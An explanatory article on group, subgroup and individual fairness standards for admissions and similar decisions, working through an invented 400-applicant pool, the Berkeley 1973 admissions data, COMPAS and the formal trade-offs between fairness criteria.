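# Individual, group and subgroup fairness: how finely a fairness standard divides people

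## Admissions decisions, protected groups and granularity

Group fairness, subgroup fairness and individual fairness are standards for judging whether decisions about people discriminate. Researchers in statistics, education and computer science apply them to university admissions, hiring, lending and criminal sentencing, where one institution sorts many people by one procedure. Each standard specifies mathematically what must be equal, or nearly equal, for the procedure to count as fair. Group fairness protects a large group on average, subgroup fairness protects every subgroup in a stated family, and individual fairness protects each person. The same admissions decisions can meet one standard and violate another.

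### Decision rules and protected attributes

A decision rule is a procedure that takes what an institution knows about a person and returns a decision. In admissions, the inputs are the contents of the applicant's file, such as grades, test scores and essays, and the output is an offer or a rejection. The rule may be a formula, a committee's habits or a mixture of the two. It may also involve chance, as when a university draws lots among applicants it ranks equally. To cover that case, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define a rule as a mapping from each person to a probability for each outcome. Under this definition, an applicant with a 30 per cent chance of an offer is treated differently from one with a 60 per cent chance, even if both are rejected.

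St George's Hospital Medical School in London once put such a rule into software. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how it worked. A member of staff wrote a program to choose applicants for interview, modelled it on the admissions staff's existing choices, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its results correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. It gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record, a bias it had copied from the panel. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

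Current procedures often combine people and software. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for a class of 7,000. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describes a process in which one staff member and one AI model score each essay, a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, and staff make every final decision. The decision rule in such a case is the whole process from application to offer, and the essay score is one input to it. The score can be accurate while the decisions that staff base on it are unfair, or the reverse.

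A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision should not discriminate on. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) write each person as ((x, x′), y), where x lists the protected attributes and x′ the unprotected ones, such as grades. The value y represents the fact that the decision should track. In admissions, y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. The decision D(x, x′) is also 1 or 0.

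Removing a protected attribute such as race from applicants' files does not make an admissions rule fair. The application form at St George's did not ask for race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Checking whether a rule is fair, however, requires data on the attribute. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had names that sounded non-European, against 5 per cent at the Westminster medical school, so a count of enrolled students would have made St George's look fairer, even though it was the school that discriminated. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without the corresponding proportion of applicants, which nobody could know because the form did not ask for race.

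### From a law to a formula

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led researchers to define fairness mathematically. It barred federally funded institutions, including universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, and barred all but the smallest employers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. Standardised tests immediately came under suspicion, and to determine whether a test discriminated, researchers first had to define discrimination in measurable terms. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of work that followed.

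In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied employment tests, defined unfair discrimination in terms of individuals, as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. Guion recognized that this definition was hard to apply, because employers have to estimate the probability of success before hiring someone and can observe success only afterwards. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined bias in terms of groups. A test is biased for a group, on this definition, if a single prediction line fitted to everybody consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for that group's members. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies afterwards found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

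In 1971 Robert Thorndike shifted attention from the test to how it is used. His criterion requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. Thorndike wrote that this standard and one based on each individual's predicted performance "will always be in conflict". Richard Darlington proved the same year that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are compatible only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is uncorrelated with group membership. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, among people who would succeed, the selection rate should be the same in every group. Computer scientists arrived at the same criterion in 2016 and called it equal opportunity.

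By the end of the 1970s this research had largely stopped. The criteria conflicted, and no calculation could show which to prefer. Thorndike wrote that the judgement depends on one's values. From 1981 until Congress banned the method in 1991, the US employment service used group-based scoring, ranking each job-seeker only against members of the same ethnic group. Two people with the same raw score could receive different ranks, so the conflict between group and individual standards affected actual applicants.

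The formulas let people outside an institution check an accusation of unfairness, though they did not settle what fairness is. Regulators depend on being able to make such checks. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use in University Admissions Reviews* (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, former head of the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in November 2026 that dozens of universities now send the division data every quarter. The division has traditionally relied on statisticians to analyse admissions data, and its staff are exploring AI for the task. Whoever does the analysis has to decide which applicants to compare. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers usually compared racial groups and gave little attention to sex, let alone to race and sex together.

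### A pool of 400 applicants

Suppose a university has 80 places and 400 applicants. Every applicant is blue or green, invented colours that stand for race, and is a man or a woman. Colour and sex are the protected attributes. Each of their four combinations, such as green women, is called an intersection and contains 100 applicants.

Suppose also that the university knows who is qualified. No real admissions office does, for the reason Guion gave, but the assumption ensures that if two fairness standards give different results for this university, the difference comes from what they require and not from doubtful measurements of merit.

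The pool comes in two versions, EQUAL and UNEQUAL, which differ only in who is qualified.

| Intersection | Applicants | Qualified in EQUAL | Qualified in UNEQUAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue men | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Blue women | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Green men | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Green women | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 400 | 160 | 160 |

Both versions contain 160 qualified applicants for 80 places. The university can fill its class entirely with qualified applicants, but it must reject at least 80 of the 160. If it fills every place, it admits 20 per cent of all applicants.

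In EQUAL, 40 per cent of the applicants in every combination of colour and sex are qualified, so qualification cannot explain a difference in admissions between blue and green applicants or between men and women. In UNEQUAL, 100 of the 200 blue applicants are qualified, against 60 of the 200 green ones, as are 100 of the 200 men, against 60 of the 200 women. The two gaps combine, so blue men are three times as likely to be qualified as green women. The table does not give the causes of these gaps. Worse schools for green children and discouragement of girls could produce them, and so could a difference in who chooses to apply. A dispute over whether admissions ought to follow such gaps or offset them can arise only in UNEQUAL.

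### Whose treatment must be equal to whose?

A demand for equal treatment is incomplete until someone answers that question. Granularity is how finely the answer divides the population, whether into large groups, subgroups or individuals.

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the admission rate, to be about equal across a few predefined groups, for instance blue and green applicants. Subgroup fairness requires the statistic to be about equal across every subgroup in a large, explicitly described family, such as all groups defined by colour, sex or both. Individual fairness applies to every pair of applicants and usually requires the university to treat similar applicants similarly.

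The number of comparisons grows quickly as a standard divides people more finely. Checking the university by colour and then by sex takes two comparisons, blue with green and men with women. Comparing each pair of the four intersections takes six, and comparing each pair of the 400 applicants takes 79,800. The number of intersections also grows with the number of attributes, from four with two yes-or-no attributes to 1,024 with ten.

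The field's vocabulary can mislead readers. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and the word "subgroup" is one example. Hutchinson and Mitchell use it for everyone who shares one value of a single attribute, such as all women, while Kearns and colleagues use it chiefly for the smaller sets defined by a combination of attributes.

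The group measures come from the testing research of the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists revived them in the 2010s. Dwork and colleagues gave the individual standard its present form in a manuscript of November 2011, published in 2012. They objected that two groups can have equal rates while the treatment is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view, since the rates don't show who within each group received the offers. Their alternative relies on a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of the decision. They concede that justifying access to such a function is among the hardest parts of their proposal. Hutchinson and Mitchell classify Guion's 1966 definition as a special case of this approach, in which two people are similar if they have the same probability of success.

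Two teams independently proposed subgroup standards in November 2017. Kearns and colleagues wanted a middle ground between group and individual standards. Group standards are easy to check because they need no assumptions about the population, but they protect only a few coarse groups. Individual standards would protect people more fully but seem to need much stronger assumptions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, were also concerned about coarseness. In their example, a lender assigns every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average, the prediction is right for the community as a whole but still harms the members who would have repaid.

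Both teams protect only subgroups that can be described from the applicants' data without looking at the decisions. In the pool of 400, at least 80 qualified applicants receive no offer, whatever rule the university adopts. Those applicants are also a subgroup, with an admission rate of zero, so every rule would fail a test that counted sets drawn up after the decisions as evidence of discrimination.

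The two proposals divide people in much the same way but make different comparisons. For admission rates, Kearns and colleagues compare each subgroup's rate with the rate for the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require predictions to be calibrated within each subgroup, so that among the members given a predicted probability v, about a fraction v have the predicted outcome. This condition compares a subgroup's predictions only with that subgroup's own outcomes. A predictor could therefore satisfy it in the UNEQUAL pool while rating green women, on average, a third as likely to be qualified as blue men.

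## Group fairness: equal averages for groups defined by one attribute

Most checks of group fairness consider one protected attribute at a time, for instance sex and then race. This is called single-attribute fairness, or marginal fairness in technical papers. Evaluators must separately choose which statistic has to be equal across groups, and that choice affects who is accepted whenever the groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified.

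### Four statistics

In the formulas, A is the applicant's sex. As before, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified, and D is 1 if the applicant gets an offer. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D = 1 | A = man) is the probability of an offer among men.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal admission rates:

P(D = 1 | A = man) = P(D = 1 | A = woman)

The formula does not include applicants' qualifications. Dwork and colleagues allow the rates to differ by a stated margin, so a university with a margin of two percentage points could admit 21 per cent of the men and 19 per cent of the women.

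Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = man) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman)

A qualified woman must be as likely to get an offer as a qualified man, but the standard sets no requirement for unqualified applicants. Equalised odds, a stricter standard from the same paper, adds the same equation for Y = 0, so unqualified men and unqualified women must also have equal chances. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who get an offer, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants who don't. Equalised odds therefore requires men and women to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

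Calibration concerns predictions. Suppose an admissions office gives each applicant a score S, its estimate of the probability that the applicant is qualified. Calibration by group requires, for every score v and each sex a,

P(Y = 1 | S = v, A = a) = v

Under the standard in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), about 70 per cent of the women with a score of 0.7 must be qualified, and the same must be true of the men. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker standard, under which men and women with the same score must be equally likely to be qualified, but that likelihood need not match the score. For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires the share of qualified people to be the same among admitted men as among admitted women.

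### Filling 80 places from the UNEQUAL pool

Suppose the university fills all its places from the UNEQUAL pool, where 100 men and 60 women are qualified, and admits only qualified applicants. Statistical parity and equal opportunity then lead to admitted classes with different ratios of men to women.

| | Under statistical parity | Under equal opportunity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men admitted | 40 | 50 |
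| Women admitted | 40 | 30 |
| Share of all men | 20% | 25% |
| Share of all women | 20% | 15% |
| Share of qualified men | 40% | 50% |
| Share of qualified women | 67% | 50% |

Under statistical parity, a qualified man can object that a qualified woman has a much better chance of admission than he does. Under equal opportunity, fewer women are admitted because fewer are qualified. If fewer are qualified because girls were discouraged at school, a woman can object that the university has carried that disadvantage into its admissions. Neither objection arises in the EQUAL pool, because admitting 40 men and 40 women satisfies both standards.

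Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity because it never forbids a perfectly accurate decision. Suppose the university gave its 160 places to the 160 qualified applicants. It would admit 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, which violates statistical parity. To reach parity, it would have to turn away 20 qualified men and admit 20 unqualified women. This argument depends on the label "qualified" being accurate. If the label understates women's ability, the same exchange could be seen as a correction. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to admissions and employment, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

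### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The share of a group that is qualified is its base rate, here 50 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalised odds cannot both hold unless the institution avoids a whole class of mistakes. Chouldechova derives this from one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of its admitted members who are qualified, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Then

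FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. Qualified people who get in make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the fraction of the group who are unqualified and get in. Dividing by 1 − p then gives the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people who get in. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

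Suppose the university can no longer tell for certain who is qualified. It admits 50 men, of whom 40 are qualified, and 30 women, of whom 24 are qualified. Predictive parity holds, because 80 per cent of each admitted group is qualified. Equal opportunity also holds, because 40 per cent of the qualified applicants of each sex get in. But equalised odds fails, because offers go to 10 of the 100 unqualified men (10 per cent) and 6 of the 140 unqualified women (about 4 per cent). The university can meet equalised odds and predictive parity together only by admitting no unqualified applicants, which makes both false positive rates zero. This is why the 50 men and 30 women in the table meet both standards.

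Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. In place of equal error rates they require that qualified men and qualified women have the same average score, y, and that unqualified men and unqualified women have the same average score, x. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of qualified people in it. In the UNEQUAL pool this gives one equation for each sex:

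Men: 100x + 100y = 100

Women: 140x + 60y = 60

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, a perfect prediction for every applicant. In the EQUAL pool both equations are 120x + 80y = 80, so many solutions exist. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions, the same two that Darlington found in 1971 for the older testing criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

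Calibration also rules out statistical parity in the UNEQUAL pool, because calibrated scores there average 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. When base rates are unequal, parity and equalised odds can both hold only in trivial cases, as Buyl and De Bie (2022) note in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. One such case is a lottery that gives each of the 400 applicants a 20 per cent chance.

This conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right about the data. The recorded reoffending rate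 was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so wherever predictive parity held, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

### What an outsider can check

Group measures are popular largely because people outside an institution can check them. Hardt and colleagues call their measures "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of decisions, outcomes and group membership. With two sexes, two decisions and two levels of qualification, a checker needs only eight counts. The checker doesn't have to open the applicants' files, rank applicants against each other or know how the decision rule works, which its owner may keep secret. A similarity metric, by contrast, requires someone to defend a judgement about every pair of applicants. Averages over large groups also give a check more statistical power, which Buyl and De Bie cite as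 a reason why group fairness is much more practical to measure than individual fairness.

Equalised odds also gives institutions a reason to improve their predictions. A university that predicts women's performance less accurately than men's has to equalise its error rates for the two sexes, and the way to do that without making worse decisions about men is to get better information about women. Hardt and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

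Statistical parity needs only data on decisions and group membership. The other measures also need Y, which is not always available. A university, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Recorded outcomes can also mislead. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents' arrest records overstate their share of crime, and Buyl and De Bie warn that error rates computed from such records are distorted too. Choosing Y also brings back some of the theory of desert that group measures seem to avoid, because a university that uses first-year grades as Y has already decided that grades are what should earn a place.

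### Three ways parity can hold while individuals lose out

Dwork and colleagues back their objection to statistical parity with three examples.

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes a case it calls reduced utility, in which a minority's most talented students go into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority shows the reverse pattern. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority's customs, recruits from finance. It can hire equal proportions of both groups and still pass over the minority's best candidates. This can happen without any intent to discriminate, because the organisation ignores group membership and so misses that a background in finance indicates different levels of talent in the two groups.

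In the self-fulfilling prophecy, an institution deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify turning the group away later. In the UNEQUAL pool, a university could admit 40 qualified men and 40 of the 140 unqualified women, and the admission rate would be 20 per cent for each sex. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder variant in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that the same pattern can arise without malice, when an institution has too little data on one group to tell which members are qualified.

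Parity for a group does not imply parity for the subsets within it, and an advertiser can exploit this through subset targeting. The advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product in the first group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the second. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group.

Equal opportunity would detect the self-fulfilling prophecy, because 40 per cent of the qualified men get in and none of the qualified women do. It would also detect reduced utility if the organisation's measure of talent is sound. It is no better than parity at preventing subset targeting. A university that has to admit 30 of the 60 qualified women could choose 30 blue ones and no green ones, and its admission rates for qualified men and women would still match.

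### Berkeley, 1973

For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women completed applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. These rates did not meet statistical parity by sex. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women at equal rates, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

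Individual departments made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. They excluded 16 of the 101 departments because those 16 had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a combined shortfall of 64 men. They then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had treated both sexes alike, and added up the results. The actual number of women admitted was 60 higher than this total, a small but statistically significant bias in women's favour.

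The six largest departments show how the gap reversed. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), a textbook treatment of the case, labels them A to F.

| Department | Applicants | Women as share of applicants | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 933 | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 34% | 37% |
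| D | 792 | 47% | 35% | 33% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 24% | 28% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 7% | 6% |

Together these departments admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, although women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six. About half the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A or B, which accepted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues removed the effect of these choices by averaging the departmental rates with the same weights for both sexes, which gave 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

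Neither the pooled figures nor the departmental ones are enough on their own. Bickel and colleagues point out that a shortfall of 50 women in one department and an excess of 50 in another would cancel out in their pooled measure. Testing the 85 departments separately has the opposite weakness, because a few will look alarming by chance. A result as bad as the worst one for women would occur by chance in a given department only 69 times in 100,000, but the probability of at least one such result among 85 departments is nearly 6 per cent.

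### Why a department is unlike a second protected attribute

Separating the departments replaces statistical parity with a conditional version. For every department k, it requires

P(D = 1 | A = man, K = k) = P(D = 1 | A = woman, K = k)

where K is the department to which the person applied. The formula compares men with women inside each department and never compares one department with another. Department A can admit applicants at ten times the rate of department F without violating it. If K were race, the same formula would let a university admit 30 per cent of blue applicants and 10 per cent of green ones, provided that men and women fared alike within each colour. A check on race and sex together therefore has to compare green women with blue men as well as with green men.

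The case for accepting differences between departments depends on a view about causes. Department is a mediator between sex and the admission decision, because an applicant's sex influenced the choice of department, which in turn influenced the chance of admission. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) introduces the term "resolving variable" for something that a protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), conditional measures suit mediators that are legitimate in this sense. Race cannot be such a mediator, because the university may not discriminate by race either.

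Whether department choice deserves that status is open to dispute. Applicants have some say over where they apply, but *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) stresses that outside influences shape the decision. Bickel and colleagues also saw such influences. They cleared the admissions committees on the whole, but wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Departments that required more mathematics were easier to enter, and girls had less preparation in it. The conditional measure therefore shifts responsibility for the gap to schools and earlier stages of education, but does not close it.

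The comparison within departments also assumes that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified, but the Berkeley data don't measure qualification. If the women who applied to an engineering department were stronger than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal told Bickel that comparing within departments could also mislead if a hidden factor affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues say that most later analyses assumed there was no such factor, and they develop tests that allow for one. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that situations calling for different judgements about fairness can produce identical statistics, in which case no oblivious measure can tell them apart.

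Berkeley's reversal could not occur in the pool of 400, because each colour contains as many men as women. If men and women have equal admission rates within each colour, they also have equal rates overall. But a university can admit men and women at equal overall rates, and blue and green applicants at equal overall rates, while rejecting every green woman. This pattern is known as fairness gerrymandering.

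## Individual fairness: similar applicants treated similarly

Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, limits how differently a university may treat any two applicants, whatever groups they belong to. The more alike they are for the purpose of the decision, the closer their chances of admission must be. Someone therefore has to judge how alike they are, and most objections to the standard concern that judgement.

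### The Lipschitz condition

The definition starts from a set of people, here the 400 applicants, and a similarity metric d. For any two people x and y, the metric gives a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0, the university has no good reason to treat the two differently. At a distance of 1, it may treat them as differently as it likes. A rule M assigns each person x a probability for each outcome, written M(x), and a second measure, D, gives the distance between two people's probabilities. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair,

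D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call a limit of this kind a Lipschitz condition. For D, Dwork and colleagues suggest the statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the differences between the two people's probabilities. If the only outcomes are an offer and a rejection, D is the difference between the two people's chances of an offer.

In an example from Fleisher (2021), *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a poorer family. The metric ignores family wealth and puts them at a distance of 0.01. If the rule gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7, the difference in treatment is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

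Statistical distance works only if the metric is scaled so that very similar people are close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people are close to 1 apart. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a measure based on ratios may be better in this respect. This measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. The choice of measure matters most when probabilities are small. If one applicant has a 1 per cent chance and another has a 2 per cent chance, they are only 0.01 apart in statistical distance, but about 0.69 apart on the ratio measure.

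### Finding the best fair rule

A constant rule, which gives everybody the same chance, always meets the condition, because D is then 0 for every pair and distances are never negative. A lottery among all 400 applicants qualifies, and so does rejecting everyone. To choose among the rules that meet the condition, Dwork and colleagues add a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome for each person is for the institution. They select the rule with the lowest expected loss.

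Finding the rule with the lowest expected loss is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the 400 applicants' chances. The expected loss is a weighted sum of these chances, and each of the 79,800 pairs of applicants adds two inequalities, one for each direction in which their chances could differ. If the university has 80 places, the chances must also add up to 80. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan describe this version in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), where the institution selects a fixed number of people and any two applicants' chances of selection may differ by at most the distance between them.

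The metric determines how much a university may favor qualified applicants. The EQUAL pool has 160 qualified and 240 unqualified applicants for 80 places. Suppose the metric puts equally qualified people at distance 0 and a qualified and an unqualified person at distance 0.3. A university that wants as many qualified students as possible should give each qualified applicant a 0.38 chance of admission and each unqualified applicant a 0.08 chance. On average, it admits about 61 qualified and 19 unqualified people. If the metric sets the distance at 0.5 or more, the university can fill all 80 places with qualified applicants.

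Dwork and colleagues separate the metric from the loss function because they do not trust the institution. A regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically supply and publish the metric, and the institution could pursue its own interests within the limits set by the metric.

### Policy B

Suppose the university adopts a rule, Policy B, for the EQUAL pool. In each of the four intersections, it admits the 20 qualified applicants whose surnames come first in the alphabet. It thus admits 20 per cent of each intersection, including half of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified ones. Policy B therefore meets statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity for groups defined by colour, sex or both.

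Under Policy B, two equally qualified green women named Adams and Young have opposite outcomes, with Adams certain of a place and Young certain to be rejected. If all qualified applicants are at distance 0 from one another, the Lipschitz condition requires them to have the same chance of a place, but the chances for Adams and Young differ by 1. One such pair is enough to violate the condition, and the pool contains 6,400.

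The university can satisfy the condition with a lottery. If it draws 80 names at random from the 160 qualified applicants, each has a one-half chance of admission. Young may still lose, and the draw could even produce the same 80 students as the alphabet did. The lottery is still fair by this standard because the condition applies to applicants' chances of admission, and Young now has the same chance as everyone who is equally qualified.

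### Why yes-or-no rules fit badly

Without a lottery, every applicant's chance of an offer is 0 or 1, so any two applicants at a distance below 1 must receive the same decision. In the EQUAL pool, a rule without a lottery must treat all qualified applicants alike and all unqualified applicants alike, so it can make 0, 160, 240 or 400 offers, but not 80.

A finer measure of merit does not help. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their test marks, out of 100, divided by 100. A cut-off at 80 admits a person with 80 marks and rejects one with 79, although the distance between them is only 0.01. Moving the cut-off just moves the problem to another pair. If the pool includes someone at every mark, each applicant must receive the same decision as the next one up, so all applicants must receive the same decision. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note more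 generally, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, that when people's possible features form a range without gaps, a yes-or-no rule meets the condition only if it gives everyone the same decision. A lottery in which each extra mark adds one percentage point to an applicant's chance would meet the condition.

Some would see this as a problem with the condition, not with cut-offs. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that a similar legal principle, which they call the Like Cases Maxim, would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age.

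Lotteries also have to be fair across the whole procedure, and checking each step separately can miss unfairness. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* proves this, and the proof carries over to the pool as follows. The university draws one of the four intersections at random and interviews only its members, so every applicant has a 25 per cent chance of an interview. If the group drawn is blue men, the interviewers give each of them an 80 per cent chance of an offer. Otherwise, they make no offers. Each step gives everyone it considers the same chance, but over both steps a blue man has a 20 per cent chance of an offer and everyone else has none.

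### Merit and the missing direction

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different individual standard, which later work calls meritocratic fairness. One applicant may have a higher chance of selection than another only if selecting that applicant has a higher expected result for the institution, so equally good applicants must have equal chances. The standard does not require equal rates across groups, but group membership can matter in judging merit. For instance, SAT scores may deserve less weight for wealthy applicants who had tutors.

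An institution that already knows who is best loses nothing by following this standard, since choosing the best never favours anyone worse. But the standard can slow down an institution that still has to learn who is best. Joseph and colleagues study an institution that chooses repeatedly among applicants from k groups and sees results only for the people it picks. It may not favour one group's applicant without good evidence that they are better, even to gather information. In the simplest case, where each group has a fixed but unknown average result, a fair learner needs on the order of k³ rounds before it can guarantee results meaningfully close to the best possible, while an unconstrained learner needs on the order of k. With ten groups, that is roughly a thousand rounds compared with ten, ignoring constant factors. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out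 that the unconstrained learner's unfair choices become rarer over time, but the total number of people it passes over for someone less qualified can be large.

The Lipschitz condition limits how much two applicants' chances may differ, but it does not specify whose chance should be higher. Suppose the university holds its lottery among the 240 unqualified applicants of the EQUAL pool and rejects everyone who is qualified. Each unqualified applicant then has a one-third chance of admission. If the distance between a qualified and an unqualified person is 0.5, this rule satisfies the condition, because their chances differ by only one third.

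| Rule for the EQUAL pool | Chance if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Lipschitz condition | Meritocratic fairness |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Policy B | 1 or 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Lottery among the qualified | 1/2 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Lottery among everyone | 1/5 | 1/5 | Passes | Passes |
| Lottery among the unqualified | 0 | 1/3 | Passes | Fails |

Ben-David and colleagues argue that a meaningful individual standard must identify who has been mistreated, as a plaintiff must in court. The Lipschitz condition identifies only a pair of people whose treatment differs too much.

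Although the condition permits the perverse lottery, it protects the qualified members of one group whenever those of another do well. If qualified men and qualified women are close together under the metric, the university cannot admit the men and turn away the women. It can favour unqualified applicants and still meet the condition only if it treats qualified applicants of both sexes badly. This is a better defence than saying that a university looking for good students would have a loss function that rules out the lottery. That reply relies on the university's aims, and the framework is built on distrust of the institution.

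Meritocratic fairness also has gaps. It permits the cut-off at 80 marks, where a single mark can separate a certain place from no chance of one. Fleisher objects that merit in actual societies reflects existing oppression, so a standard based on merit is likely to reproduce that oppression. In the UNEQUAL pool, meritocratic fairness permits a lottery among the qualified that gives blue men 30 places on average and green women 10.

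### Who supplies the metric?

Dwork and colleagues say the metric should ideally capture who is truly similar for the task, or otherwise be society's best current approximation, open to public discussion and revision. They point out that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores and formulas that combine test scores with grades. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the definition "outsources" the problem of fairness to whoever finds the metric.

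Researchers have tried to learn the metric from human judgements instead of specifying it by hand. People find it difficult to put a number on the distance between two applicants, so several methods ask easier questions. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k. An earlier method by Ilvento used the same kind of question but needed error-free answers and a few numerical distances, neither of which Olson and colleagues require.

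They assume that the true metric has the form

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)

where x and y list two people's features and K is a table of weights for single features and pairs of features. They also assume a pattern of errors. If j and k are equally far from i, the expert's answer is a coin toss. If the squared distance to j exceeds the squared distance to k by 2, the expert correctly picks k about 88 per cent of the time. The algorithm makes a rough estimate of all the distances, derives a first version of K from it, and then adjusts K step by step to make the experts' answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true K as the number of people and the number of steps grow. In their experiments, a rule trained to be fair under the estimated metric was similarly fair under the true one.

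The proof requires answers to a fixed fraction of all possible questions. With 100 applicants there are 485,100 possible questions, so even 1 per cent is nearly 5,000 answers. A panel could feasibly provide that many, and the resulting weights would apply to later applicants too. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses a related shortage of data, in networks where developers have similarity information for only some pairs of people.

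More data cannot settle which features should count. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, put that question to 234 people, using pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had very similar criminal records, but a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If showing race made people more willing to accept the different ratings, Nguyen and colleagues would have taken that as a reason to leave race out of the metric.

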